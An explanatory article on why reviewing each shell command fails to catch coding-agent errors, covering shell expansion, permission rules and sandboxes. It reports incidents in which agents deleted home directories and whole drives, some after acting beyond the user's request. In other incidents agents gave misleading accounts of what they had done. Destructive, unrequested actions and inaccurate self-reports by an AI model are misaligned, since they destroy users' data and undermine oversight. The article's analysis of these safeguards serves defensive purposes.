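# Why reviewing each shell command fails to catch agent errors

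## What happens between a proposed command and its effects

An AI coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by issuing commands, editing files and reading the results. Most of the commands go to a shell, the text interface of Unix-like systems, where one line can list a directory or delete it. Many products therefore show the user each command and wait for approval before running it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works.

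Reviewing each command relies on a person being able to tell what it will do by reading it. Often they can, but several steps take place between the command and its effects, and some of them use information that the command's text does not contain.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so another program, called the harness, has to run the commands it proposes. Anthropic's developer guide *Bash tool* explains that the model's reply includes a structured request naming a command, such as `ls *.py`, and the developer's application runs that command in a shell and returns the output. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness also provides file access, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together, according to Anthropic's glossary. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes the same cycle for its agent, Codex, which calls the model, performs the actions in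 the model's output, and repeats until the task is complete or the user cancels it.

In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The model requests `npm test`, the harness runs it, and the output shows three failures. On the next turn, the model reads the source and test files. It then edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the last turn, the model writes a sentence to the user and makes no further requests. Larger jobs can involve dozens of such actions in sequence, each based on what the model has read so far. If the user refuses an action, the model receives a rejection message instead of the output and typically tries another approach.

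### Rules, prompts and sandboxes

Before running a command, the harness checks whether it needs the user's approval. An allow rule is a stored setting that lets matching commands run without a prompt. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(npm test *)` covers `npm test` with any options after it. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code checks rules that forbid a command first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Some read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, normally run without a prompt.

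These rules match the text that the model wrote, before the shell processes it. Claude Code splits a line at operators such as `&&` and `;`, so allowing one command does not allow another chained after it. But an allow rule for `devbox run *`, which starts commands inside a development environment, also allows the deletion command `devbox run rm -rf .`. A rule meant to limit the download tool `curl` to GitHub addresses, a kind of pattern Anthropic calls "fragile", fails to match when the address is in a variable, as in `URL=http://github.com && curl $URL`.

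A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, whatever the command's text looks like. According to a guide from the University of Vermont, the operating system's kernel enforces these limits in Claude Code, on both the command and every process it starts. Permission rules, by contrast, place no constraint on a shell command's process once it is running, according to teaching slides from UT Austin. OpenAI likewise gives Codex separate settings for when the agent asks for approval and for what it can reach. A sandbox can block a command that tries to access system files, but it will not stop a command from deleting the wrong folder inside the project, because the agent needs write access there to do its job.

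Users can also turn off approval prompts. In a full access mode, commands run without prompts or a sandbox. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` setting removes nearly all prompts, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Anthropic also offers an intermediate option, auto mode, in which a second model acts as a risk classifier and decides whether a proposed command may run. Wang and colleagues reported that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but auto mode now does so for most shell commands. Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode by default, while Enterprise accounts still start with manual approval.

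### What the permission prompt shows

Before running a command, the harness asks the user to approve it in a permission prompt. Anthropic's documentation shows an example from Claude Code, with the heading "Bash command", the description "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The user can accept, accept and stop being asked about `npm test` commands, accept and switch to auto mode, or refuse.

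The model that wrote the command also writes the description, which states what the model intends to do. This is useful for spotting a bad plan but much less useful for spotting a bad command, because a model that has misjudged a path will describe the path it intended. The command line is exact, but the shell has not yet expanded it, so the reviewer sees a variable's name instead of its value and an asterisk instead of the files it matches. The pictured prompt also omits the working directory and the line in the project's `package.json` file that determines what `npm test` runs, which could be anything from a unit test to a script that wipes a database.

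A harness can do better in some cases. In auto mode, when a write would pass through a link and land outside the project, Claude Code may leave the decision to the user instead of the classifier, with a prompt that names the path where the write will land. To find that path, the harness has to check the disk as well as the command.

### From text to argument list

POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, fixes the order in which a shell processes a line. This account follows the edition from The Open Group (2024). The result is an argument list, which is the words a program receives after the shell finishes its replacements.

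The shell first splits the line into words and operators and finds where each command starts and ends. It replaces variables later, so a semicolon stored in a variable is an ordinary character and cannot begin a second command. The shell expands aliases, which are user-defined abbreviations, during the first step. Claude Code loads the user's aliases and functions from the shell's startup file, so even `rm` may run something different on a particular machine.

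Next comes expansion, the replacement of symbols by other text. In one pass from the beginning of a word to its end, the shell handles four forms:

- a tilde at the start of a word becomes the user's home directory, taken from the variable `HOME`;
- a name after a dollar sign, such as `$DIR`, becomes the variable's value, or nothing if it has none;
- `$(command)` becomes the output of the command in the parentheses;
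- `$((2+3))` becomes the result of the arithmetic.

In the third form, command substitution, the shell runs the inner command to get its output before it starts the outer one. `echo "$(git clean -f)"` therefore deletes untracked files before `echo` prints anything, though a reviewer could mistake it for a line that only prints text.

Quoting turns off some of this processing. Single quotes keep every character literal. Double quotes still allow expansions that start with a dollar sign, but they disable the tilde and wildcards and keep the result as one word. So `~/old` is in the home directory, while `"~/old"` refers to `old` inside a folder named `~` in the shell's current directory.

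After these replacements, the shell splits the results into separate words, by default at spaces, tabs and newlines. It splits only text from an unquoted variable, command or arithmetic form. It does not split the path that replaces a tilde, so if the name of a home directory contains a space, `~/notes` stays one word while `$HOME/notes` becomes two.

The shell next replaces each wildcard pattern, such as `*.txt`, with the names of the files that match it at that moment, in sorted order. An asterisk does not match a slash, and it skips hidden files, whose names begin with a dot. If nothing matches, the shell passes the pattern to the program unchanged, as though it were a file name. Under the standard, a directory that the shell lacks permission to read counts as having no matches.

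Last, the shell removes the quotation marks that were in the original line. Quotation marks that came from a variable's value remain as ordinary characters and don't protect spaces. If a script stores a path with quotes around it and then uses the variable unquoted, the shell still splits the path at any space and leaves the stored quotation marks in the resulting arguments.

Not every shell follows the standard exactly. According to GNU's *Shell Expansions*, Bash first performs an extra step called brace expansion, which turns `{src,lib}/tmp` into `src/tmp` and `lib/tmp`. Zsh, the default shell on macOS, departs further. Unless the user changes its settings, it does not split unquoted variables, and it stops with an error when a wildcard matches nothing. Claude Code can run commands in either shell, so a reviewer needs to know which one is running.

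When a command sends output to a file with `>`, the shell opens that file and normally empties it before the program starts. The command `sort names.txt > names.txt` therefore empties `names.txt` before `sort` can read it, even though it looks like it sorts the file in place.

### What the program and the operating system add

The program interprets the words it receives from the shell by its own rules. The argument list doesn't show which words the model wrote and which came from a wildcard. If a directory contains a file named `-delete`, an unquoted asterisk can add that name to the arguments of `find`, a search tool that treats `-delete` as an instruction to delete files. For this reason, Claude Code's manual mode asks for approval of `find` commands with an unquoted wildcard, although it allows plain searches without asking. Some programs also do their own pattern matching. In `find .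 -name '*.tmp'`, the quotes stop the shell from expanding the asterisk so that `find` can match the pattern itself.

Other programs treat an argument as more code to run. `sh -c` passes a string to a second shell, which goes through the whole sequence again, including expansion and quote removal. A Python script opens whatever files its source code specifies, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code's file rules do not cover such access.

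The operating system still has to resolve each path to a file or folder. A path that begins with a slash starts at the root directory, which contains all others. Any other path starts from the working directory, so `build/cache` can refer to different folders in two consecutive commands. Either kind of path may include a symbolic link, which redirects to another location. If `cache` links to a folder that several projects share, `rm -r cache/*` deletes the shared files, but the command looks the same as it would for an ordinary folder.

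The files that a shell command affects can also change after the permission prompt appears. When Claude Code's own file tools open a file, they check that its path still leads to the location that the permission check approved. Shell commands have no such check. The shell looks up wildcard matches when the command runs, which may be minutes after the prompt first appeared.

### One command, several argument lists

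Take `rm -r $DIR/*`. The program `rm` deletes files, `-r` extends the deletion to folders and everything in them, and the usual purpose of the line is to clear out the folder that `DIR` names. Suppose that the working directory is `/home/ana/site`, and that it has a folder of its own named `build`, which holds `index.html`. A shell that follows POSIX then produces these results:

| Value of `DIR` | Command text | Words that reach `rm` | Effect |
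|---|---|---|---|
| `/tmp/out` | `rm -r $DIR/*` | `-r`, `/tmp/out/app.js`, `/tmp/out/lib` | Clears the folder, except for hidden files |
| `/tmp/old build` | `rm -r $DIR/*` | `-r`, `/tmp/old`, `build/index.html` | Deletes `/tmp/old`, if it exists, and a file of the website; leaves the intended folder alone |
| empty | `rm -r $DIR/*` | `-r`, `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home`, `/tmp`, `/usr` and so on | Tries to delete every visible item under the root |
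| `/tmp/old build` | `rm -r "$DIR"/*` | `-r`, `/tmp/old build/a.txt`, `/tmp/old build/b.txt` | Clears the intended folder |
| `/tmp/out` | `rm -r "$DIR/*"` | `-r`, `/tmp/out/*` | Looks for one file named `*`; normally fails and deletes nothing |
| empty | `rm -r "$DIR"/*` | `-r`, `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home`, `/tmp`, `/usr` and so on | Tries to delete every visible item under the root |

For the first three rows a permission prompt would show the same twelve characters.

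In the second row, the shell replaces `$DIR` to get `/tmp/old build/*`, then splits the result at the space. The first half, `/tmp/old`, is a complete path with no wildcard, so the shell passes it to `rm` unchanged. The second half, `build/*`, doesn't begin with a slash, so the shell looks for matches in the working directory, which happens to contain a `build` folder. Without that folder, `rm` would receive the literal text `build/*` and report that no such file exists.

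If the variable is empty, the slash after it remains, so `$DIR/*` becomes `/*`, which matches everything visible at the top of the file system. (`rm -r $DIR` would be harmless, because an empty unquoted variable produces no word at all and `rm` would report an error for having nothing to delete.) Permissions would protect much of the operating system from an ordinary user's `rm`, but not the user's own files. Quoting the variable fixes the problem with spaces but not the one with empty values, as the last row shows. For empty values, the standard provides `${DIR:?}`, which makes the expansion fail with an error when the variable is empty or unset, so `rm` never starts.

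A reviewer can approve a command without noticing that a variable in it will be empty. Suppose a model issues `export DIR=/tmp/out`, which the user approves, and then `rm -r $DIR/*`. Both commands look right when read in order, but the effect of the second depends on whether they run in the same shell process. In a harness that follows Anthropic's *Bash tool* guide, one shell process stays alive between commands, so `DIR` keeps its value and the second command clears `/tmp/out`. Claude Code starts a separate process for each command, and according to Anthropic's tools reference, an exported variable does not carry over to the next one. The second command then expands to `rm -r /*`, which targets everything under the root directory, unless `DIR` also had a value in the environment where Claude Code started.

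Claude Code treats any `rm` on a wildcard directly beneath a variable as a possible deletion from the root, and no allow rule can approve such a command in advance. In manual mode, this guarantees a prompt, but the user still has to find out what the variable contains.

### Where the information about an error lies

Some errors are visible in the command's text. If the user asked the agent to clear the `build` folder and the agent proposes `rm -r src`, anyone who knows the request and roughly what `rm` does can spot the mistake. The same is true of `rm -rf /`. Careful reading is enough to catch errors like these, but a reviewer may stop reading carefully after dozens of prompts.

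Reviewing some commands requires knowing the shell's rules. `DIR=/tmp/out rm -r $DIR/*` appears to set the variable and then use it, but the shell expands the arguments before it applies the assignment, so `$DIR` has whatever value it had earlier, quite possibly none. A reviewer can spot this error from the command alone, but only by knowing the order in which the shell processes it. Software that inspects commands must also apply the rules correctly. Anthropic's guide to the Bash tool includes a small checker that rejects shell operators. According to the guide, the checker misses the pipe in `cat data.txt|grep x` because its word-splitter treats `data.txt|grep` as a single word, whereas a shell splits it at the pipe into two commands.

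The remaining errors depend on the state of the machine or on the code that the command runs. Even an expert in shell commands can't tell from the command alone what value a variable holds, whether a folder exists, where a link points or what the script behind `npm test` contains. Someone has to check by printing the variable, listing the directory or opening the script.

Knowing the rules helps a reviewer suspect a problem in this last group, but not confirm it. An expert who sees `rm -r $DIR/*` knows that a space or an empty value would be disastrous, but not whether either is present. Refusing every such command would stop many harmless ones, while approving them all would let through the third row of the table. Claude Code's classifier addresses part of this problem. By default, it blocks a recursive forced deletion, such as `rm -rf "$VAR"`, if the conversation available to the classifier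 never assigns the variable a value. It lifts the block when the model writes the actual path into the command, so a reviewer can compare that path with what the user asked for.

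## Quoting errors: a deleted home directory and deleted drives

A command can spell out every path and still delete the wrong thing, because the shell may give a character an unintended meaning. Users of several coding agents lost files this way in 2025 and 2026. On Macs and Linux machines, an unquoted tilde made deletion commands target the user's home directory. On Windows, the quoting broke when agents passed a path from one shell to another, and the deletion started from the root of the drive.

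### The command that deleted a home directory

On December 8, 2025, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin reported that Claude Code had wiped their Mac. According to Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, the user had asked for a cleanup of packages in an old repository. Claude Code ran this command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The `f` in `-rf` tells `rm` not to ask for confirmation. The shell replaced the tilde with the path of the home directory, so `rm` received five words (`name` stands for the user's account):

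```
-rf
tests/
patches/
plan/
/Users/name/
```

`rm` processes its targets in order, so it removed the three project folders first and then started on the home directory, where it deleted the user's documents, downloads and application data. It also deleted the keychain, where macOS stores passwords, so Claude Code could no longer log in to Anthropic's servers. By the time the user tried to recover the files, the Mac's solid-state drive had already cleared the freed space.

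The tilde caused the deletion, and nobody has established why the model wrote it. Docker blames the trailing slash, but `rm -rf ~` would have deleted the same folder. In a message quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2025), Claude read the log afterwards and told the user that the other instance had "accidentally included" the home directory, which doesn't explain the error. Docker's guesses include that the model took "clean up" to cover the home directory and that it copied a pattern from its training data. The repository may also have contained a folder named `~`, though neither account mentions one.

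The user's permission mode is unknown too. Docker discusses `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, an option that turns off Claude Code's prompts, but does not show that LovesWorkin had used it. If prompts were on, the user either approved the command or had an allow rule that covered it. The case is poor evidence about reviewers because there may not have been one. This kind of loss can also happen without the option. Docker describes an October 2025 case in which Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the root directory of a Linux system and deleted every file owned by its user, Mike Wolak, who had not used the option.

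A reviewer would probably have reached the tilde after reading several plausible deletions. *The blast radius principle* (2026) places the command third and last in a list of cleanup steps for a half-migrated JavaScript project, after one line that deletes a `packages` folder and another that deletes two configuration files. The tilde comes at the end of the command. The developer Waylon Walker thought the first half of the command looked fine and that the error "still feels pretty obvious", but expected to miss a similar one in a longer script. Walker also pointed out that anyone who had already approved `rm` would have had no chance to read the command.

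In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command ('rm -rf ~') During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd reported losing personal documents on a Mac in August 2025 after Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ran `rm -rf ~`. The command contained nothing else to distract a reader from the tilde.

### A folder named ~

An agent or a person may also type `rm -rf ~` for what seems a good reason, which is that the working directory contains a folder named `~` that should not be there. A quoting mistake is the usual way to create one. In a post on barish-me.pages.dev, a developer described doing it by hand while writing a backup script:

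1. The script contained the line `BACKUP_PATH="~/backups"`. The quotation marks kept the tilde literal.
2. The next step was `mkdir -p $BACKUP_PATH`, which creates a folder. The shell inserted the variable's value but did not check that value for tildes, so `mkdir` made a folder named `~` in the working directory, with `backups` inside it.
3. The developer listed the directory and saw two items, `job.sh` and `~`.
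4. To remove the stray folder, the developer typed `rm -rf ~`. This tilde was unquoted, so the command deleted the home directory.

The deleted files included the developer's login keys for a server that did not accept passwords. A session that was still open made it possible to create new keys.

Docker describes a GitHub issue from November 28, 2025, in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with an unquoted `rm -rf ~`.

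This version is harder to catch than LovesWorkin's, where the user had asked for a repository cleanup and the command reached outside the repository. Here the user may well want the folder gone, and the model's description of its goal, deleting a stray folder named `~`, would be accurate. A reviewer who lists the directory first will find that folder, which makes the command look even more correct. To see the error, the reviewer has to know that the shell expands an unquoted `~` to the home directory.

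Several ways of writing the command do reach the right folder. In this table the home directory is `/home/ana`, and the working directory is a project that contains a folder named `~`:

| Command | Target that reaches `rm` | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -r ~` | `/home/ana` | The home directory |
| `rm -r ~/backups` | `/home/ana/backups` | The user's real backups, if that folder exists |
| `rm -r "~"` | `~` | The stray folder |
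| `rm -r \~` | `~` | The stray folder |
| `rm -r ./~` | `./~` | The stray folder |

The last form is the safest. `./` means "in the working directory", and because the tilde no longer comes first in the word, the shell doesn't expand it, with or without quotation marks. The equivalent in PowerShell, the current Windows shell, is `.\~`, which Microsoft's *about_Parsing* uses to enter a folder named `~`.

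Using `./~` is safer when a command passes through two shells. Suppose an agent writes `sh -c 'rm -r '~''`. The tilde is unquoted, although it appears to be inside single quotes, because the first quoted piece ends just before it and an empty quoted piece begins just after it. The outer shell joins the three pieces into one word, `rm -r ~`, and doesn't expand the tilde because it isn't at the start of that word. The inner shell then receives a bare tilde and expands it. With `./~` instead, the inner shell would delete the stray folder as intended.

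### How a path loses its quotation marks on Windows

The Windows losses also involve nested quoting, or quotation marks inside other quotation marks. An agent working in PowerShell can use `cmd /c` to run a single command in `cmd.exe`, the older Windows shell. The command in these cases was `rmdir /s /q`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. A lone backslash passed to `rmdir` means the root of the current drive.

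Passing a command from PowerShell to `cmd` adds a step that Unix-like systems do not have. A Windows program receives its command line as text instead of a finished argument list and has to parse it itself, as a post on Microsoft's blog The Old New Thing explains. PowerShell therefore splits the agent's command into arguments and joins them back into one string, which `cmd` then parses by its own rules. The page *quoting-issues-with-powershell*, in the documentation for Microsoft's cloud tool Azure CLI, warns that a symbol has to survive both rounds of parsing.

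A Cursor user gave the fullest first-hand account in June 2026, in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. The user had asked the agent to move a project folder from the desktop to drive D:. The move succeeded, and the agent then decided on its own to delete the empty folder left behind. With the path shortened, it ran:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\work\site\""
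```

The agent described the command as "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd". It deleted about 200 GB from drive C:, including most of the installed software, and the user had to reinstall Windows.

The following reconstruction is based on Microsoft's rules for the two shells and the error output the user saved. It assumes the outer shell was PowerShell, as in similar cases that Cursor's staff have explained.

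1. PowerShell meets the first quotation mark and begins a string. In Bash, the `\"` that comes next would be a literal quotation mark inside the string. According to Microsoft, PowerShell does not treat a backslash as an escape character, so the string ends there. Its contents are `rmdir /s /q \`.
2. The path follows, now outside any quotation marks, and PowerShell starts a new argument for it. The pair of quotation marks at the end of the line is an empty string and adds nothing. This argument is `c:\work\site\`.
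3. PowerShell joins the arguments with spaces and puts quotation marks around the one that contains spaces. The result is `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \" c:\work\site\`.
4. `cmd` strips the opening quotation mark and the closing one and keeps the text after them, as Microsoft's reference page for the command describes. That leaves `rmdir /s /q \ c:\work\site\`.
5. `rmdir` now has two folders to delete. It starts with `\`, the root of the current drive.

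The second step is the least certain. If PowerShell had kept the path attached to the string, `rmdir` would have received `\c:\work\site\`, which is not a valid path. The saved output supports the split. It contains about 95 KB of "access denied" messages for protected files, with paths such as `\PROGRA~1\CMAKE_~1\…` that begin with a bare backslash. These paths should have begun with the drive letter if `rmdir` had received `C:\`, as the user concluded. Replacing `rmdir /s /q` with `echo` would test the reconstruction safely. If the reconstruction is right, the output will show a stray backslash ahead of the path.

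PowerShell does have ways to put a quotation mark inside a string. Microsoft's *about_Quoting_Rules* gives two, a backtick before the mark or a second mark beside it. A correct version of the agent's command would be:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q ""c:\work\site"""
```

PowerShell turns each doubled quotation mark into a literal one, and `cmd` removes only the outermost pair, so the path keeps its own quotation marks. A reader used to Bash would probably find this line more suspicious than the one that emptied the drive.

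Updating PowerShell would not have helped. Version 7.3 changed how it passes quotation marks to other programs, but Microsoft kept the old method for `cmd.exe`, and PowerShell ends the string in the agent's command before it passes anything on. The simpler fix is to stay in PowerShell and use its own deletion command, `Remove-Item -LiteralPath 'c:\work\site' -Recurse -Force`.

### Other deleted drives

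The same nested command appears in reports about different products. In October 2025, a Cursor agent tried to delete a project folder called `[episodeId]` on the F: drive, according to *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor*. PowerShell's `Remove-Item -Path` treats square brackets as a wildcard, so the agent's first attempt did not match the folder. The agent listed the folder with the brackets escaped, tried again to remove it, and then used `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"…\""`. The user lost everything on the drive. This last command has the same form as the one from June 2026 and is a more likely cause than `Remove-Item`, which the report's title names as the trigger. With `-LiteralPath`, which takes brackets literally, the agent would not have needed `cmd`.

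Brackets like these are common in web projects because some frameworks use them to mark a variable part of an address. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe described a similar loss in Antigravity, Google's coding agent. The agent tried to delete a folder named `[id]` with `rd /s /q`, another name for the same command. It ran for more than 16 minutes and deleted the application's source code.

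In January 2026 or soon after, a Cursor agent running an OpenAI model tried to remove a stray folder named `US` and deleted most of drive D: instead. In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, the agent's explanation mentions logged paths that start with a bare backslash, as in the June case. The user had turned on Cursor's file-deletion protection, but Cursor's staff replied that it covers the editor's built-in file tools, while `rmdir` runs directly in the shell.

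A Codex user published the command for a folder named `qa,comma` in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*. It has the same nested form, but the user reported losing only the contents of the workspace. The user suspected that the target was missing and `rmdir` had defaulted to the working directory, which seems unlikely because `rmdir` reports an error when it has no target. By the rules above, the target would again have been the root of the drive. A sandbox that allowed writes only inside the workspace would explain the limited damage, although the user doesn't mention one. OpenAI did build its own Windows sandbox for Codex after finding Windows' existing isolation tools unsuitable.

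The best-known Codex case is harder to reconstruct because the accounts describe the faulty script without reproducing the full line. In February 2026, a Reddit user reported that Codex had emptied drive F: while clearing out `pycache` folders, which hold temporary Python files. According to Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026), the script escaped quotation marks with a backslash before calling `cmd /c`, which reduced the path to `\`. Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, gives the same cause. ITdaily's *ChatGPT Codex erases hard drive after minor typo* adds that the script repeated the deletion each time it looped. TechRounder's *When Your AI Deletes Your Drive* gives the target as `F:\`, which would have had the same effect if F: was the current drive. It also reports that Codex was in its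 full-permission mode.

Two other Antigravity cases ended with an empty drive, but the evidence for a quoting error is weaker. In July 2026, a user asked the agent to delete the working folders from its current session and start again. The agent deleted the contents of the C: drive. In a message that the user posted in *CRITICAL BUG*, the agent apologized for having run `rmdir /s /q \`. That command is consistent with a quoting error, but it comes from the agent's own account, and the post does not include the original command.

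In the other case, from late 2025, a photographer identified as Tassos M was building an application to sort photos when Antigravity tried to clear the project's cache. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. A commenter in the forum thread *computer, please do something* relayed the user's theory that a space in a folder name caused the error, but a space alone does not easily produce that result, and the cause remains unknown. Without quotation marks, `d:\photo app\.vite` would break into `d:\photo` and `app\.vite`, neither of which is the root of the drive.

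Replying to *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, Cursor's staff called the problem "a known class of bugs on Windows" and explained that the two shells interpret quotation marks and backslashes differently, so a path can be reduced to the drive root. The model was Anthropic's Opus 4.7. *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash* describes a user losing at least 128 GB in the summer of 2026 while running Cursor's own Composer model. The agent again blamed bad quoting in a `cmd /c rmdir` command. Models from three companies have therefore produced this error. A plausible reason is that `\"` is correct in Bash and many programming languages, so it appears far more often in their training data than PowerShell's alternatives.

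### What a reviewer could have seen

In most of these cases, nobody was asked to approve the destructive command. The agents in the June 2026 case, the October 2025 case and the case that lost 128 GB all ran commands automatically. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* reports that Antigravity was in Turbo mode, which runs terminal commands without asking, when it emptied Tassos M's drive. The July 2026 user blamed automatic execution in one post and the habit of clicking "approve" in another. Evidence of how well people review commands therefore has to come from experiments.

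A prompt could have shown a reviewer the mistake in LovesWorkin's command. Anyone who knows that `~` means the home directory can see that it has no place in a repository cleanup, without knowing anything about the machine. The mistake is a little harder to spot when the command is meant to delete a folder named `~`, because the reviewer has to remember that the shell expands the tilde even when a folder with that name exists.

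An approval prompt for the June 2026 command would have shown the full path of the right folder inside what look like correct quotation marks. A reviewer who compared the path with the user's request, or opened the folder, would have confirmed that it was the right one. The Codex user who lost a workspace also wrote that "the user sees a safe-looking command". To find the error by reading, a reviewer would need to know that PowerShell ignores the backslash and that `cmd` then strips the remaining quotation marks. To work out which drive was at risk, the reviewer would also need to know the current drive, because that is what `\` refers to. The same command run from drive D: would have emptied D:, even though the only path in it begins with `c:`.

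A reviewer could get by with refusing any deletion that PowerShell hands to `cmd`. This cruder rule would block some correct commands, including the one with doubled quotation marks, but little would be lost because the agent can use `Remove-Item` instead. OpenAI gave Codex much the same rule in March 2026. The change, *add specific tool guidance for Windows destructive commands* (iceweasel-oai, 2026), instructs the model not to build destructive commands across shells and to verify the target's full path before any recursive deletion.

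Verifying the path would not have protected the June 2026 user, because the path was correct when the agent wrote it and PowerShell separated it from its quotation marks afterwards. The agent's command included a line of Python that checked, after the deletion, whether the old desktop folder still existed. That check would have given the same result whether `rmdir` had removed only that folder or most of the drive.

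## A wildcard and a missing folder: the Gemini CLI file loss of 2025

Some errors arise from a sequence of commands, each of which makes sense if the one before it worked. In July 2025, Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, seemed to destroy a user's files while moving them to a new folder. The user later found them elsewhere on the drive, so the explanation that spread in the press, that the files had overwritten one another, was wrong. Files do get lost this way, though, and a reviewer can't predict the loss from the command's text.

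### What the user reported

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a cybersecurity firm, was trying out Gemini CLI after some experiments with Claude Code. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the case to July 21. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project". Readers quoted much of the session in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces:

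1. The agent could not rename the folder while working inside it, so it tried another approach.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to create the new folder. The two dots stand for the parent folder, in this case the desktop.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. On Windows, the asterisk in a `move` command matches files but not folders, so the files left and the subfolders stayed.
4. It then tried to move the subfolders individually.
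5. Gupta looked on the desktop and saw no new folder. The agent couldn't find it either, and told Gupta, "I have lost your data."

A few days later, Gupta published an analysis written with the help of AI and admitted to knowing almost nothing about the Windows command line. According to the analysis, `mkdir` had failed and the agent hadn't detected the failure, so each file took the missing folder's name and overwrote the previous one until only the last remained. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) repeated this account, as did a Mashable report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*.

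### How files can overwrite one another

The commands for moving a file can also rename it. If the destination is an existing folder, the file goes into that folder and keeps its name. If nothing exists there, the file takes the destination as its new name. So `move notes.txt ..\archive` can either put the file in the `archive` folder or rename it to `archive`, depending on whether that folder exists.

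Suppose a folder holds `notes.txt`, `plan.txt` and `todo.txt`, and no `archive` exists beside it. A script moves the files one at a time and overwrites without confirmation:

| Step | Files left in the folder | What `archive` is |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `notes.txt`, `plan.txt`, `todo.txt` | Nothing yet |
| Move `notes.txt` | `plan.txt`, `todo.txt` | A file containing the notes |
| Move `plan.txt` | `todo.txt` | A file containing the plan; the notes are gone |
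| Move `todo.txt` | None | A file containing the to-do list; the plan is gone too |

Every step reports success. People ran into the first half of this problem long before coding agents existed. Microsoft's blog The Old New Thing describes a customer whose software expected a folder named `TPS Cover Sheets` but found a file with that name.

The full loss needs a separate command for each file. One `move` or `mv` command with a wildcard behaves differently, because the program can tell that it has several files and only one destination. With the same three files and no `archive`, the results are:

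| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `move * ..\archive` in `cmd` | An error; all three files stay |
| `Move-Item * ..\archive` in PowerShell | `notes.txt` becomes `archive`, then an error; the other two stay |
| `mv * ../archive` on Linux | An error; all three files stay |
| `for f in *; do mv "$f" ../archive; done` in Bash | Only the to-do list survives |

The PowerShell result is based on a warning in Microsoft's *Move-Item* documentation, and a commenter in the Hacker News discussion tested the Linux result. Two commenters reported that `cmd` stops with "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", while another said it creates the missing folder. Neither behavior would overwrite anything.

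### Where the files went

Gupta's session log is labeled as a PowerShell conversation, but PowerShell's rules probably did not apply. According to *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, Gemini CLI runs the agent's commands on Windows in `cmd.exe`. If `mkdir` had failed, the wildcard move should have either stopped with an error and left the files where they were, or created the folder on the desktop. Overwriting would have left one last file there under the name `anuraag_xyz project`, but a commenter who read the log found no sign of it. According to Microsoft, `move` prompts for confirmation before it replaces a file, except in a batch script.

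One commenter guessed that `mkdir` had succeeded but created the folder somewhere unexpected. This fits a comment Gupta later posted on the project's issue tracker, which frontpage quotes at the end of its copy of the discussion. Gupta wrote that the files were in the root of the C: drive. "I should have searched my system more thoroughly," Gupta wrote, and blamed the agent's messages and the later analysis by Gemini and Claude for being misleading. Gupta still considered the bug valid, though much less severe. The AI Incident Database still lists the files as permanently deleted.

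Nobody has established how they got there, but broken quoting would explain it. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, which by default adds a backslash before any quotation mark inside an argument that it passes to a Windows program. In that case `cmd` would have received this:

```
mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"
```

The first backslash makes the path start at the root of the drive. The root has no parent, so the two dots do nothing, and the new folder is `C:\anuraag_xyz project`. The path in the `move` command would have been altered in the same way, sending the files to the same place. The user in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* likewise blamed broken quoting when a deletion aimed at one folder started from the root of the D: drive. Gupta was luckier because the misdirected command only moved files.

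If this reconstruction is right, both commands worked, but the agent wrongly concluded first that the files were on the desktop and then that it had destroyed them.

### What approving each command would have shown

A permission prompt for the `mkdir` command would have shown the folder Gupta had asked for, and the next prompt would have shown the files going into it. Given that information, a careful reviewer would reasonably have approved both.

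Whether the second command was safe depended on the result of the first. To judge it, Gupta needed to know whether the folder existed, in the published account, or where it had ended up, in the likelier one. When the second prompt appeared, Gupta could have seen that something was wrong by glancing at the desktop. But a prompt for `move` draws the reviewer's attention to the move, and someone who has just approved `mkdir` has little reason to inspect what it did.

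Some of this checking can go into the commands themselves. In `mkdir archive && mv * archive/`, the shell runs the second command only if the first returns a success code. This prevents the move when `mkdir` fails, but not when it creates the folder in the wrong place. WinBuzzer reported that Gupta's analysis recommended having the agent check the disk after each change. Testing only whether the folder existed might not have helped, because the same faulty quoting could have made the test find the folder on C:. Listing the folder with `dir` would have been better, because `dir` prints the full path above the files, so the agent or the user could have seen that the folder was not on the desktop.

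A reader comment on Slashdot gives a version of the problem that long predates agents:

```
cd /
cd $targetdir
rm -rf *
```

If the target folder doesn't exist, the second line fails, but by default the shell still runs the third line and starts deleting at the root. A reviewer who sees the three lines as separate prompts can tell little from the last one about what will be deleted, because `rm -rf *` contains no path.

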